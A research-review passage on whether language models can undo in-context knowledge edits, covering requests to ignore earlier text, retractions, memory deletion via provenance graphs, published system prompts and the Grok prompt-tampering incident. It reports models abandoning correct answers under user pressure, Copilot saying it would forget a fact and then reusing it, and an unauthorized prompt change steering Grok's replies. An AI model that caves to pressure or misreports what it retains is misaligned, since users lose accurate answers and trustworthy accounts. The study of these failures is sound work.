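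Steering may be more useful for explaining reversal than for performing it. If continuous reversal tokens work by changing whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory, adding one to an edited prompt should lower the value along $u$ at layer 16 of Llama 3.1. If the original answer returns while that value stays the same, the tokens must work some other way, perhaps by weakening the edited answer itself. Both the tokens and the direction exist for Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, so the measurement would require little more than rerunning the edited prompts.

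## Conversation experiments that ask a model to disregard or correct a statement

An ordinary user cannot train reversal tokens or change a model's activations, but she can ask the model to disregard a statement in the conversation that she suspects is false. Her request takes the place of the reversal token.

In the Darrieux example, she could write "Ignore the text above", "The statement about Darrieux's mother tongue was false" or "Darrieux's mother tongue is French". Each produces a prompt of the form $e \oplus c \oplus p(s,r)$, where $c$ is her request. The first two requests do not contain the word "French", so the model has to supply it from its weights, unless another part of the prompt, such as an IKE demonstration, contains it. The third puts the answer in the prompt, so a model with no information about Darrieux could copy it, just as it could copy "Italian" if she had written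 that instead.

Restating a fact is therefore a second in-context edit that competes with the first. When it works, the model gives the original answer but may still be taking it from the prompt, as GPT-2 XL mostly did in Jin and colleagues' test with a true and a false sentence. If an application later shortens the conversation and drops the restatement but keeps the edit, the model will probably answer "English" again. Restating the fact also requires the user to know the answer already, so it doesn't help someone who is asking to find out.

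### Requests to ignore earlier text

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, ran the experiment closest to reversal, because it compares each answer with what the same model says when nobody has tried to mislead it. A simulated user argued for one wrong option in a multiple-choice question, starting with a weak suggestion and ending with strong insistence. The model's own replies stayed in the history. After an attempt at recovery, the model answered again, and Shnaidman measured what remained of the pressure as a "hysteresis gap":

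$$\Delta = p_{\text{recovery}}(w) - p_{\text{clean}}(w)$$

Here $w$ is the wrong option, and the two terms are its probabilities after the recovery attempt and in a clean conversation. The experiment tested seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU-Pro (harder questions from many subjects). A model-benchmark pair counted as restored only if the average gap was at most 0.025 and the model's accuracy and certainty were also close to their values in a clean conversation.

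| Recovery attempt | Pairings restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| User retracts the false claim | 2 |
| System message warns about the earlier pressure | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the dialogue | 11 |
| Reconstructed factual state replaces the dialogue | 12 |
| Dialogue deleted or cut | 14 |

Requests rarely restored the clean state completely, but some of them came close. For four of the models, Shnaidman reports the average probability of the wrong option at each stage, given here in percent:

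| Model and benchmark | Clean | After pressure | After the request to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TruthfulQA | 17 | 90 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 9 | 93 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro | 8 | 97 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 8 | 93 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU-Pro | 8 | 96 | 36 |
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 11 | 83 | 35 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU-Pro | 9 | 92 | 75 |

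On TruthfulQA, the request removed 99% of the effect of the pressure in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 96% in the larger Qwen model. It removed only 20% in Mistral on MMLU-Pro. Every model did worse on MMLU-Pro, perhaps because a model that is less sure of its own answer is less able to return to it.

These dialogues put much more pressure on a model than a single false sentence does. The average gap was 0.303 after pressure, compared with 0.046 to 0.165 in control conditions where the false answer appeared in the conversation without a user arguing for it. A plain one-sentence edit may therefore be easier to cancel than the headline results suggest. Traces of pressure persisted, however. In five pairings with large gaps, cutting everything except the weak suggestion lowered the average gap only from 0.462 to 0.278, and the gap reached zero only when the weak suggestion was cut too.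 The histories also contained the model's own earlier agreement with the user, so Shnaidman could not separate the effect of the claims from a tendency to stay consistent.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested written answers instead of option probabilities. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings, then had a simulated user contradict the model for up to four turns. As soon as the model adopted the false answer, they saved the conversation and tried several continuations. In one comparison, every continuation ended with the same request to answer from the model's own knowledge, "disregarding any prior claims", so only the history differed.

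Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases when given the full conversation, and in 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral reply. The Qwen and DeepSeek models showed no reliable difference. An earlier run on the same 46 Llama conversations gave 7 correct answers with the full history, so the exact rate depends on technical details of the set-up.

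When models failed to return to the original answer, they often refused or hedged rather than endorsing the false one. In the earlier run, which covered five models, 126 responses to the full history included 68 correct answers, 36 refusals or hedges, 20 endorsements of the false answer and 2 other answers. A model asked to disregard the conversation may simply become unsure. Matching accuracy would count a hedge as a failed reversal, although a hedge is much less harmful to a user than a confident falsehood.

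Some models needed little help to return to the correct answer. When Dutta and colleagues repeated the question with the full conversation in context, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered correctly in all 62 cases and Qwen 3.5 (4 billion) in 185 of 199, but Llama 3.2 did so in only 24 of 300. Six larger models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, answered correctly in 79 of 87 cases with the conversation history and 75 of 87 without it. For most of these models, adopting the false answer seems to have been a concession to the user that had little effect on the next answer. Knowledge edits differ because an IKE prompt changes the answer to the question itself.

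Such requests are also weak outside factual dialogue. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), Kapetanovic and colleagues found that models grading other work drift toward earlier scores they have seen, even after being told to disregard them. Fine-tuning can make a model obey "ignore the context" much more reliably, as Minder and colleagues' steering experiments showed, but a user cannot fine-tune a model from inside a conversation.

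### Retractions and the words they repeat

A retraction is more informative than a general request because it identifies the statement that no longer holds. But to identify it, the user often repeats the false answer just before the question, where the model can easily copy it.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with dialogues in which a speaker revises preferences about meals, music or learning. In one dialogue, the speaker first prefers visual material, later switches to reading, and then remarks that "visual" was an earlier choice and is no longer current. When asked for the latest preference, Qwen2.5-7B still answered "visual".

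The label "no longer current" does help. Qwen answered with an old value in at least three quarters of the dialogues when a late mention of the old value had no such label, and in about one quarter when the mention was labelled as historical. The position of the mention also matters. Moving a labelled mention closer to the question, while keeping the same messages and number of mentions, raised Qwen's rate of old answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave an old answer in either arrangement.

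By analogy, "It is not true that Darrieux's mother tongue is English" could work less well than a retraction that leaves out the word "English". Nobody seems to have compared the two on facts that a model learned in training. Leaving out the false answer would not be enough by itself, because the retraction in Shnaidman's experiment was only a statement that the user's previous claim was incorrect, and it restored just two pairings.

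Like a reversal token, a retraction cannot change the vectors of earlier text. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, studied the consequences using sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, and has to give up that reading at "ran". By then the model has computed its vectors for "the deer". Across 22 models, the abandoned reading still affected how the model interpreted later sentences, about three quarters as much as a sentence in which the deer really is the object.

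Ding similarly found that in 8 of 9 models, a false value kept influencing predictions after a later sentence had explicitly corrected it. In most of those models, the influence reached later text through the positions after the false statement rather than through the statement's own words.

Later text can also undo a successful correction. In Pythia, a research model with 160 million parameters, Guo and colleagues repaired the internal signal that let the model find an updated value. The repair corrected 92.8% of the failures when the question came directly after the update, but only 8.7% of the same failures when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between.

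If an application can edit the conversation, rewriting earlier turns works better than adding a late retraction. In 167 saved conversations, Dutta and colleagues replaced the user's false assertions and the model's false answer with quotations marked as unverified. The claim was still in the prompt, but neither the user nor the model endorsed it. The number of false answers fell from 70 to 13.

### Restating the original fact

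Supplying the right answer works much better than asking a model to disregard the wrong one. Shnaidman added a block of trusted evidence, built from the benchmarks' answers, after the full history of pressure. Average accuracy was 92.9% with this evidence, compared with 36.8% after the request to ignore the pressure.

The evidence supplied new answers rather than reversing the effect of the pressure. On MMLU-Pro, the seven models averaged 90.3% with the evidence, while Qwen2.5-1.5B gets only about 27% of those questions right in a clean conversation (calculated from the reported failure rates). Most of the extra correct answers must therefore have come from the evidence. The hysteresis gap also became negative, at $-0.055$, because the wrong option was less probable than it had been before any pressure.

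Dutta and colleagues directly tested whether it matters if a correction is true. They used 115 conversations in which a model had adopted a false answer to a question it had earlier answered correctly twice. The conversations came from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then gave the model a true or false correction, either alone or with a passage of verified evidence for the true answer. The table shows how many responses contained the correct answer, according to an automated check.

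| Correction | No evidence | With evidence for the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | 110 of 115 | 114 of 115 |
| False | 7 of 115 | 33 of 115 |

The answer named in the correction mattered far more than the evidence. Switching from a true to a false correction reduced the number of correct answers by 103 without evidence and by 81 with it, whereas adding evidence increased the number by 4 for true corrections and by 26 for false ones. A stricter grader, which the researchers had checked against human judgments, marked 108 answers correct for a true correction without evidence and 24 for a false correction with evidence against it.

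False corrections also succeeded in most cases, although the model had known the answers to all of these questions. They should have failed if true corrections worked mainly by bringing back what the model knew, so the figure of 108 is not by itself good evidence of recovery. In a separate test, Dutta and colleagues gave a false correction along with true evidence to models that were still answering correctly, and only 22 of 115 answers stayed correct. Whether a model had already adopted a false answer therefore made almost no difference.

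A user of one of these models can usually get a true answer by stating it, and an attacker who speaks later can usually replace it again. The three models are small and all ran in compressed form, so larger models may weigh evidence better. The result still shows why a correct answer after the true fact is restated is not evidence that the edit was reversed.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared how easily six simulated peers could mislead or correct a model. Four open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, read the peers' answers and then answered again. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, 62.9% of correct first answers became wrong, compared with 15.6% when the peers disagreed. When all six were right, the share of wrong first answers that became correct rose less, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

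The comparison has a weakness that Qu and colleagues acknowledge. Only questions that a model first got wrong can show a beneficial change, and those questions are probably harder. The averages also hide large differences between the models, given here as percentages:

| Model | Correct answers that became wrong, mixed peers → all wrong | Wrong answers that became correct, mixed peers → all correct |
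|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 → 95.5 | 55.6 → 98.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 → 79.6 | 44.0 → 59.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7 → 61.3 | 24.4 → 39.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5 → 18.4 | 3.2 → 5.0 |

Qwen followed a unanimous group nearly every time, whether the group was right or wrong. It gained less from correct peers partly because it had often followed them already when they disagreed. In Mistral, correct peers helped slightly more than wrong peers harmed. The pattern in the title comes mostly from Qwen and Llama, and it does not show that true corrections are generally weaker than false ones.

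Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the damage from peers who all gave the same wrong answer, but did not solve the problem in general. Asking them to reflect before giving a final answer made them less likely to change their answers, whether correct or wrong.

Ignoring the conversation altogether has a similar drawback. Dutta and colleagues tried a policy of asking the model the question twice more in fresh conversations whenever its answer changed, and keeping the result only if both answers agreed. On two models, this reduced lasting false answers from 2 in 200 to none. On a separate set of conversations with genuine corrections, it also reduced correct answers from 163 in 200 to none, because the model has no access to the correction in a fresh conversation.

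### Successive updates with no answer in memory

Some of the best-known evidence that models cannot "forget" comes from tasks with no original answer to restore. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a long stream of assignments such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: plain". Each of 46 keys received between 3 and 400 values, mixed with the values of the other keys. At the end, the model had to give the latest value of every key.

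Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates $n$:

$$A(n) \approx a - b \ln n$$

Accuracy therefore fell about as much from 10 to 20 updates as from 100 to 200. At moderate loads, most wrong answers were earlier values of the same key. Larger models stayed accurate at higher loads, but context window size had no significant effect. In a further test with the input length fixed, accuracy still fell as the question included more keys.

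Telling the models to forget barely helped. Near the end of the stream, Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a particular key. With 100 updates per key, this improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. When the models made errors, they now tended to return values from just before the instruction, a pattern that did not appear for keys without an instruction. Because the instruction names the key, it may draw attention to the values the model is supposed to forget, much like a late mention of an old preference.

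A fake exchange worked better than a request. Wang and Sun inserted a question about the current values, an invented reply, and a new message announcing a fresh set of updates. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates as it had on 30 to 45 without it. The exchange makes everything before it look like a finished task, just as a BOS token makes earlier text look like a finished document. It is not known whether the exchange would also bring back a fact from a model's weights, but anyone with access to a chat model could test this.

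The values in this experiment are random words, so a model has no parametric knowledge of which one is current. Even if the model ignored all the values before the instruction, it would have to find the answer in the text after the instruction. The test therefore measures how well a model selects one passage over others in the same prompt. A model could do badly on this test and still return to "French" when asked to ignore a sentence about Darrieux.

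Guo and colleagues found that the model can select the wrong value even when it has the right one available. In a simple version of the task, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors were old values of the correct key. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the current value from the model's final layer in the preference dialogues. When Qwen answered with an old value, the classifier still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%, compared with at most 6.4% when they shuffled the training labels.

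Their explanation is that the old values compete with the current one for attention. In a simplified one-layer transformer, with attention scores $s_c$ for the current value and $s_1, \ldots, s_k$ for the old ones, the odds of copying the current value are

$$\frac{P(\text{current})}{P(\text{any old value})} = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $T$ controls how sharply attention favours the highest score. If all the scores are equal and there are nine old values, the current one wins only 10% of the time. By the same reasoning, a false claim that a conversation repeats in five places should be harder to replace with one restatement than a claim that appears once. The formula does not cover a return to memory, because a fact in the weights has no position in the prompt that could receive a score.

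Placing a reminder of the current value directly before the question raised accuracy from 16% to 99% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 5% to 98% in Mistral 7B, but only from 42% to 65% in Llama 3.1 8B. Older text can therefore still determine the answer even when the restatement is in the best possible position.

*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian et al., 2026) reports a similar weakness in 2,000 longer dialogues, where models did well until the conversation contained material they were supposed to forget. When Guo and colleagues ran part of that benchmark on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was almost the same for multiple-choice and free answers, but old preferences made up 82.1% of the errors in free answers, compared with 29.4% in multiple choice. Multiple-choice tests, including Shnaidman's, may therefore understate how often models repeat outdated statements in ordinary conversation.

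### Pretended forgetting

The models that "pretend to forget" withhold facts stored in their weights, not statements in the prompt. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro and colleagues trained them to respond to a pair of special markers. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should reply "forgot" if the markers enclose "Paris" and answer normally if they enclose "Japan".

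Models without this training scored 0% when simply instructed to forget. With the same prompts, they also scored 0% on questions they were supposed to answer, probably because they failed to produce the required format, so the result is weak evidence about whether models can comply. Adding five worked examples raised the forgetting score of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) to 90%, but the model had mostly learned to reply "forgot" and answered only 25% of the questions it should have answered.

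The evidence for the phrase "pretend to forget" is also less direct than the phrase suggests. In the published example, "Paris" appears at one of the last tokens of the prompt, while the switch to "forgot" happens in the final layer at a later token. Takashiro and colleagues also counted the layers in which the correct answer was the most probable token. By their definition, this count could reach 32 in the 7-billion-parameter models, but the averages were between 0 and 0.42. The answer was clearly available somewhere in the computation, but in most layers it was not the most probable token at the point where the model chose its reply.

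Prompts can suppress knowledge in the weights without fine-tuning the model that answers, but plainly worded instructions do this poorly. In *CAP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an instruction lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on hazardous biology questions only from 88.8% to 85.0%, whereas prompts from a specially trained generator lowered it to 35.9%. The knowledge returns when those prompts are removed.

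The classifier results suggest that "English" would remain readable inside a model that has agreed to ignore the edit and answered "French", since competing values in a prompt can stay readable when the model does not use them. If so, a later question or a further mention could bring the edited answer back. Nobody seems to have measured whether the edited answer stays readable when the edit contradicts a fact the model learned in training.

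### Frontier models and later inferences

The experiments with retracted facts used open models, most of them small, but Guo and colleagues tested more capable models on updates. With 256 old values in the prompt and brief reasoning allowed, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Reasoning models can therefore solve the simple form of the task, which Wang and Sun had found difficult for every model they tested up to May 2025.

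Models still make errors on harder versions. In warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40. Nine of Claude's 22 failures occurred because its response reached the length limit. Both models were right in all 40 cases when the prompt stated the final position directly. Each operation in these logs depends on the results of earlier ones, so a model has to work out the current state step by step. Dropping one statement after a retraction is a different skill, and these scores are weak evidence about whether the models could do it. No published test appears to have given a 2026 frontier model a false fact, retracted it, and compared the result with a conversation that never contained it.

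A gap that matters more in practice is what happens to conclusions a model drew from a statement before the user retracted it. Suppose a model accepts that Darrieux's mother tongue was English, and then writes that she probably grew up in an English-speaking household and needed a coach for her French roles. The user then says that the statement about her mother tongue was false. The user does not mention the household or the coach, and both claims remain in the prompt in the model's own words. Ding's residue after corrections is the nearest evidence, but it concerns later predictions of the corrected value, not inferences from it. A researcher could use MQuAKE to test this by stating one false fact, letting the model answer a question that depends on it, retracting the fact, and then asking a second question that depends on the same fact.

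## Systems that store or hide corrections

False inferences such as Darrieux's English-speaking household can spread beyond the conversation that produced them. In a chatbot product, the software around the model saves conversations, summarizes them and inserts parts of them into later prompts, so an edit can still affect the model's answers in a later chat that seems unrelated.

### How an edit reaches later prompts

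An edit reaches the most users through the system prompt, text that a developer or operator places at the start of every conversation. One sentence there can change an answer for every user until someone removes it.

A memory feature has a similar effect for a single user by storing facts from her chats and inserting them into new ones. When OpenAI introduced the feature in ChatGPT, deleting a chat did not erase the memories drawn from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. According to OpenAI's current help page, "Delete and turn off memory" leaves past chats in place, and "Don't mention this again" only makes further references less frequent.

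Software can also condense many chats into a summary. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new system that does this in June 2026, designed partly to deal with stale and incorrect memories. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that users can read and correct the summary, and a feature called Sources lists chats, files and memories that contributed to an answer. This makes wrong statements easier to find, but OpenAI warns that Sources may not show everything that shaped a response.

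Text can also enter the prompt through retrieval, when an application searches a user's files or the web and pastes in what it finds. According to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, if a user disconnects the app that supplied a file, ChatGPT can no longer access the file, but conversations that already used it remain.

The model's replies can also preserve an edit. A user who looks for where the false fact entered the conversation may overlook the replies that repeat it.

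### Why deleting the matching messages fails

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) tried to remove personal facts from three commercial chatbots in August 2026. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, used a fact again in the exchange after the user asked it to forget that fact. The user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to forget a fact and also deleted it from the list of saved memories. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact but later referred to it, because the original message was still in the chat history.

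Gemini lets users delete individual messages. In Ohrimenko's test, the user wrote "I live in Paris" and then asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. Ohrimenko deleted that statement and a later exchange that named Paris, but the remaining replies mentioned swimming in the Seine and visiting the Louvre. When the user then asked for a job application that named a preferred city, Gemini 3.6 Flash chose Paris. Ohrimenko ran the conversation outside France, so the user's location does not explain the answer.

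Each demonstration is a single conversation, so it shows that these failures occur but not how common they are. The Gemini case also shows that searching for the deleted fact is inadequate, because a reply about the Seine reveals the city without naming it.

Limiting the model to recent messages does not solve this either. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the model received only the last five messages. These no longer included the user's statement about Paris, but they did include a reply based on it, and the model used that reply to produce another answer about the same place.

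### Tracking which messages depend on which

Ohrimenko's solution is to delete a message together with everything the model wrote while that message was in its prompt, and everything that followed from those replies in turn. Let $\mathrm{context}(m')$ be the set of messages the model received when it wrote $m'$. The messages to delete are then

$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' :\, m \in \mathrm{context}(m')} \mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

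The definition applies to each dependent message in turn, so it covers chains of any length. It is deliberately strict in that a reply counts as dependent if the model could have used $m$, whether or not it did. Ohrimenko suggests that some applications could instead estimate how much $m$ influenced each reply and keep the replies it barely affected.

The software finds these messages with a provenance graph, which has a point for each message and an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if message $i$ was in the context for message $j$. It follows the arrows from the unwanted message and deletes every message it reaches.

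Suppose a user is planning a season of Darrieux films, and the software saves a summary that it later uses in a new chat:

| Message | Content | Messages in its context |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Plan for the season, and a reply | 1, for the reply |
| 3 | False statement that Darrieux's mother tongue was English | None |
| 4 | Acknowledgement from the model | 3 |
| 5–8 | Two questions about hiring a cinema, with answers | For each answer, its own question |
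| 9 | Summary that mentions the film season and calls Darrieux a native English speaker | 1–8 |
| 10 | Fixed greeting in the new chat | None |
| 11 | Request for a programme note | None |
| 12 | Programme note claiming that Darrieux needed a coach for her French roles | 9 and 11 |
| 13–14 | Question about opening times, and an answer | 13, for the answer |

Here $\mathrm{Dep}(m_3)$ contains messages 3, 4, 9 and 12. A search for the false statement would find message 3 and probably the summary, but it could easily miss the programme note, which does not mention a mother tongue. Deleting only message 3 would leave the summary and the note.

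Ohrimenko proposes replacing the summary with a new one written from the remaining sources, in this case messages 1, 2 and 5 to 8, so the user would not lose everything in it. The application could then answer message 11 again from the new summary.

How much must be deleted depends heavily on what the application puts in each context. If it always included the previous exchange, message 12 would be in the context for message 14, so the answer about opening times would also have to be deleted, along with every later reply. Many chatbots include recent messages by default, so strict deletion of an early message could erase most of a long conversation.

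The graph also misses some connections. If the user had written in message 13 that the part about the French coach was too long, her message would repeat the false claim, but no arrow would lead to it, because the software records what the model received, not what the user read. If message 3 had come from a retrieved document, someone would also have to correct or remove that document, or the next search could retrieve the claim again.

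### How well deletion by dependency worked

Ohrimenko built DeLLM, a system that stores messages outside the model and keeps the graph. For each question, it gives the model at most five stored messages, which it selects by similarity of meaning. Small contexts add fewer arrows to the graph, so a deletion removes fewer messages.

In one experiment, 100 invented users each stated ten facts about themselves and later asked to delete one. Another used TOFU, a collection of invented author profiles, with 40 facts to delete and 400 to keep. Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with a model that received the full history and a model with no memory, which could only answer correctly by guessing. A language model graded the answers, and the table gives the percentage correct before and after the deletion requests.

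| Model and system | Deleted facts, TOFU | Deleted facts, personas | Kept facts, TOFU | Kept facts, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, no memory | 32.5 | 1 | | |
| GPT-4.1 nano, full history | 75 → 70 | 100 → 96 | 62 → 62.3 | 100 → 99.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, DeLLM | 95 → 27.5 | 100 → 2.5 | 83.5 → 89.3 | 100 → 100 |
| GPT-5 nano, no memory | 35 | 1.7 | | |
| GPT-5 nano, full history | 89 → 95 | 100 → 98.5 | 74.1 → 74.2 | 100 → 100 |
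| GPT-5 nano, DeLLM | 92.5 → 37.5 | 100 → 2.5 | 76.3 → 85.3 | 99.7 → 100 |

DeLLM reduced accuracy on deleted facts to roughly the level of guessing without lowering accuracy on the other facts. Accuracy on deleted facts was at most 2.5 percentage points higher than that of the model without memory, a difference of one fact out of 40 on TOFU.

With the full history, the requests had little effect, and GPT-5 nano afterwards answered more questions about the TOFU facts it had been asked to delete. Ohrimenko suggests that the requests quoted the facts and so placed them closer to the questions, much like a retraction that repeats a false answer. This was not a fair test of a deletion feature, because the model had no means of removing anything from the conversation and could comply only by ignoring text that was still in its prompt.

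DeLLM's small contexts reduced accuracy on 100 conversations between people, where an answer might lie outside the five selected messages. GPT-4.1 nano scored 79% with DeLLM and 84% with the full conversation, while GPT-5 nano scored 69% and 76%.

Ohrimenko also measured how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in each response, and these scores leave some doubt about how complete the deletion was. For deleted persona facts on GPT-4.1 nano, the overlap was 20.4% with DeLLM and 1.5% with no memory. The extra overlap may come from ordinary words in longer replies, but it could also include traces of the deleted facts that the grader did not count as correct answers.

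Ohrimenko also used 20 of the invented people to compare the graph with a simpler method, which deletes every message similar enough to the request. At a similarity threshold of 0.2, the model still correctly answered 9% of questions about deleted facts, while accuracy on kept facts fell from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required a threshold of 0.1, which reduced accuracy on kept facts to 25.8%.

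In this comparison, the model with similarity-based deletion received all remaining messages, whereas DeLLM supplied at most five. Some of DeLLM's advantage may therefore come from showing the model less text. Running DeLLM with its graph switched off would separate this effect from the graph's, but Ohrimenko does not report that test.

The deleted facts were invented, so the models had no original answers to return to. If the graph is complete and the remaining context is neutral, deletion by dependency should bring back "French" after an edit about Darrieux, just as cutting the editing text out of a single prompt does.

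### Published system prompts

Some developers openly use system prompts to supply facts missing from a model's weights. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* gives January 2025 as the end of that model's reliable knowledge. The version dated 9 November 2026 includes a notice that Anthropic suspended two newer models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored access on 1 July. Anthropic adds that the model knows of these events only from the notice.

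For most of these facts, the weights probably contain no competing answer. A closer parallel to a knowledge edit is Anthropic's instruction to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of NEDA's, which no longer operates. Much of the training data presumably dates from when NEDA's helpline was open. A perfect reversal token would cancel this correction and might send a user in distress to the closed helpline.

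The dated versions also show how a prompt can change an answer while the model stays the same. On 23 October 2026, the Haiku 4.5 prompt listed Claude Fable 5.1 among Anthropic's most recent models. By 9 November, it listed Fable 5.2 instead. Developers can remove such statements once a model has learned the information in training. According to daily.dev's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Anthropic removed a clarification about Donald Trump's presidency from the prompt for Opus 4.7, whose training data covered it.

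This disclosure is useful but incomplete. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic acknowledges in *System prompts* that other chats use unpublished versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a tool missing from its published prompt. The model described unpublished blocks of text with rules for that tool, memory and web search.

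Anthropic also sometimes adds reminders to the end of a user's message. The listed reminders concern behaviour rather than facts, but if an edit were added there, a reversal token at the start of the question would not reverse it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not for their frontier systems. Signatories to the European Union's AI Code of Practice are asked to include the system prompt in a Model Report, which is not the same as showing it to users.

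### The Grok prompt incident

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics, including video games, baseball and HBO Max. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck received a similar reply when she posted a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", the Associated Press reported in *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial politics was ‘unauthorized’* (2025).

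xAI explained the episode nearly two days after the change. Its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The modification directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, so it was an instruction rather than an edit to a single fact.

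xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process. It promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing software. It had blamed an employee for a similar change in February, when the prompt told Grok to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, according to the Associated Press.

Another incident tested the new policy on 7 July, when an update to what xAI called an "upstream code path" led Grok to post replies with Nazi references. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update* reported that xAI removed the code and promised to publish the new prompt. But Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the instructions xAI blamed did not appear in the published prompt history. He attributed the gap to xAI updating the public copy by hand.

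Grok then found some of its own earlier output through web search. According to an xAI statement that Willison quoted, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then changed the prompt again. Deleting the original posts from Grok's history would not have removed copies on other people's pages.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's survey still listed xAI's prompt collection as regularly updated, but in April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major laboratory to publish the prompts of its chat products. He may not have counted xAI, or xAI may have stopped updating its collection. Either way, a public collection of prompts does not prove that a particular answer was generated using one of them.

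### What a full record can establish

During the May incident, Renée DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, called for audit trails for chatbot outputs and disclosure of manual changes to a model's behaviour. To test whether an edit caused an answer, an auditor would need considerably more than the system prompt:

| Part of the record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact input in order, including memories, documents and text added to the user's message | Any hidden sentence could have supplied the answer |
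| The source of each passage and the contexts of earlier replies | These supply the arrows of the provenance graph |
| The exact model version | Different weights can give a different original answer |
| Sampling settings, special tokens and any steering | These can change the output without adding readable text |
| The full output | Software may filter or shorten what the user sees |
| A log of who changed the prompt and who approved it | The input alone cannot show whether a change was authorised |

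With this record, the auditor can run the same input with and without the suspected editing text $e$. If the model samples its answers, each version needs many runs. The estimated effect is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \hat{P}(\text{English} \mid \text{full input}) - \hat{P}(\text{English} \mid \text{input without } e)$$

Suppose the model answers "English" in 96 of 100 runs with the text and in 2 of 100 without it. The difference is 94 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

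Removing passages one at a time can give the wrong result when an edit has spread. If a prompt contains both message 3 and the summary in message 9 from the Darrieux example, the model may still answer "English" whichever one the auditor removes, and she might conclude that neither mattered. She needs to remove the whole of $\mathrm{Dep}(m_3)$. To learn how the conversation would have gone without the edit, she also needs to regenerate the dependent replies.

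A replay can show what caused an answer, but not whether the answer was true. The record also cannot show why someone made a change, although a log of edits and approvals would identify who was responsible.

Keeping this record conflicts with a user's wish to delete it. Ohrimenko's definition requires only that deleted messages no longer reach the model, so an application could hide them from the model and still keep them for auditors. That would be enough to undo a false fact about Darrieux, but not for someone who wants a company to erase confidential information.

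### What an outside user can establish

Without the record, a user can still compare answers, for example by asking about Darrieux in an ordinary chat and again in ChatGPT's temporary mode, which OpenAI describes as working without memory. If the ordinary chat repeatedly gives "English" and the temporary one "French", stored information is a likely cause. If both give "English", the cause could be the system prompt, a retrieved page or the weights.

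Sending the question through a developer's API can remove some of the product's hidden text. Anthropic's updates to its chat prompts, for example, do not apply to its API. But API access does not guarantee that the model receives only the question. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI's published prompts include text that xAI adds to requests through its own API.

Repeated patterns can also expose a change. Grok made nearly identical points in response to different questions, so Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded its response, and xAI's statement later supported her. The pattern was visible because the change affected so many unrelated conversations. An edit that altered only Darrieux's mother tongue would leave no such pattern. Statistical detection requires output probabilities, which many current interfaces don't provide.

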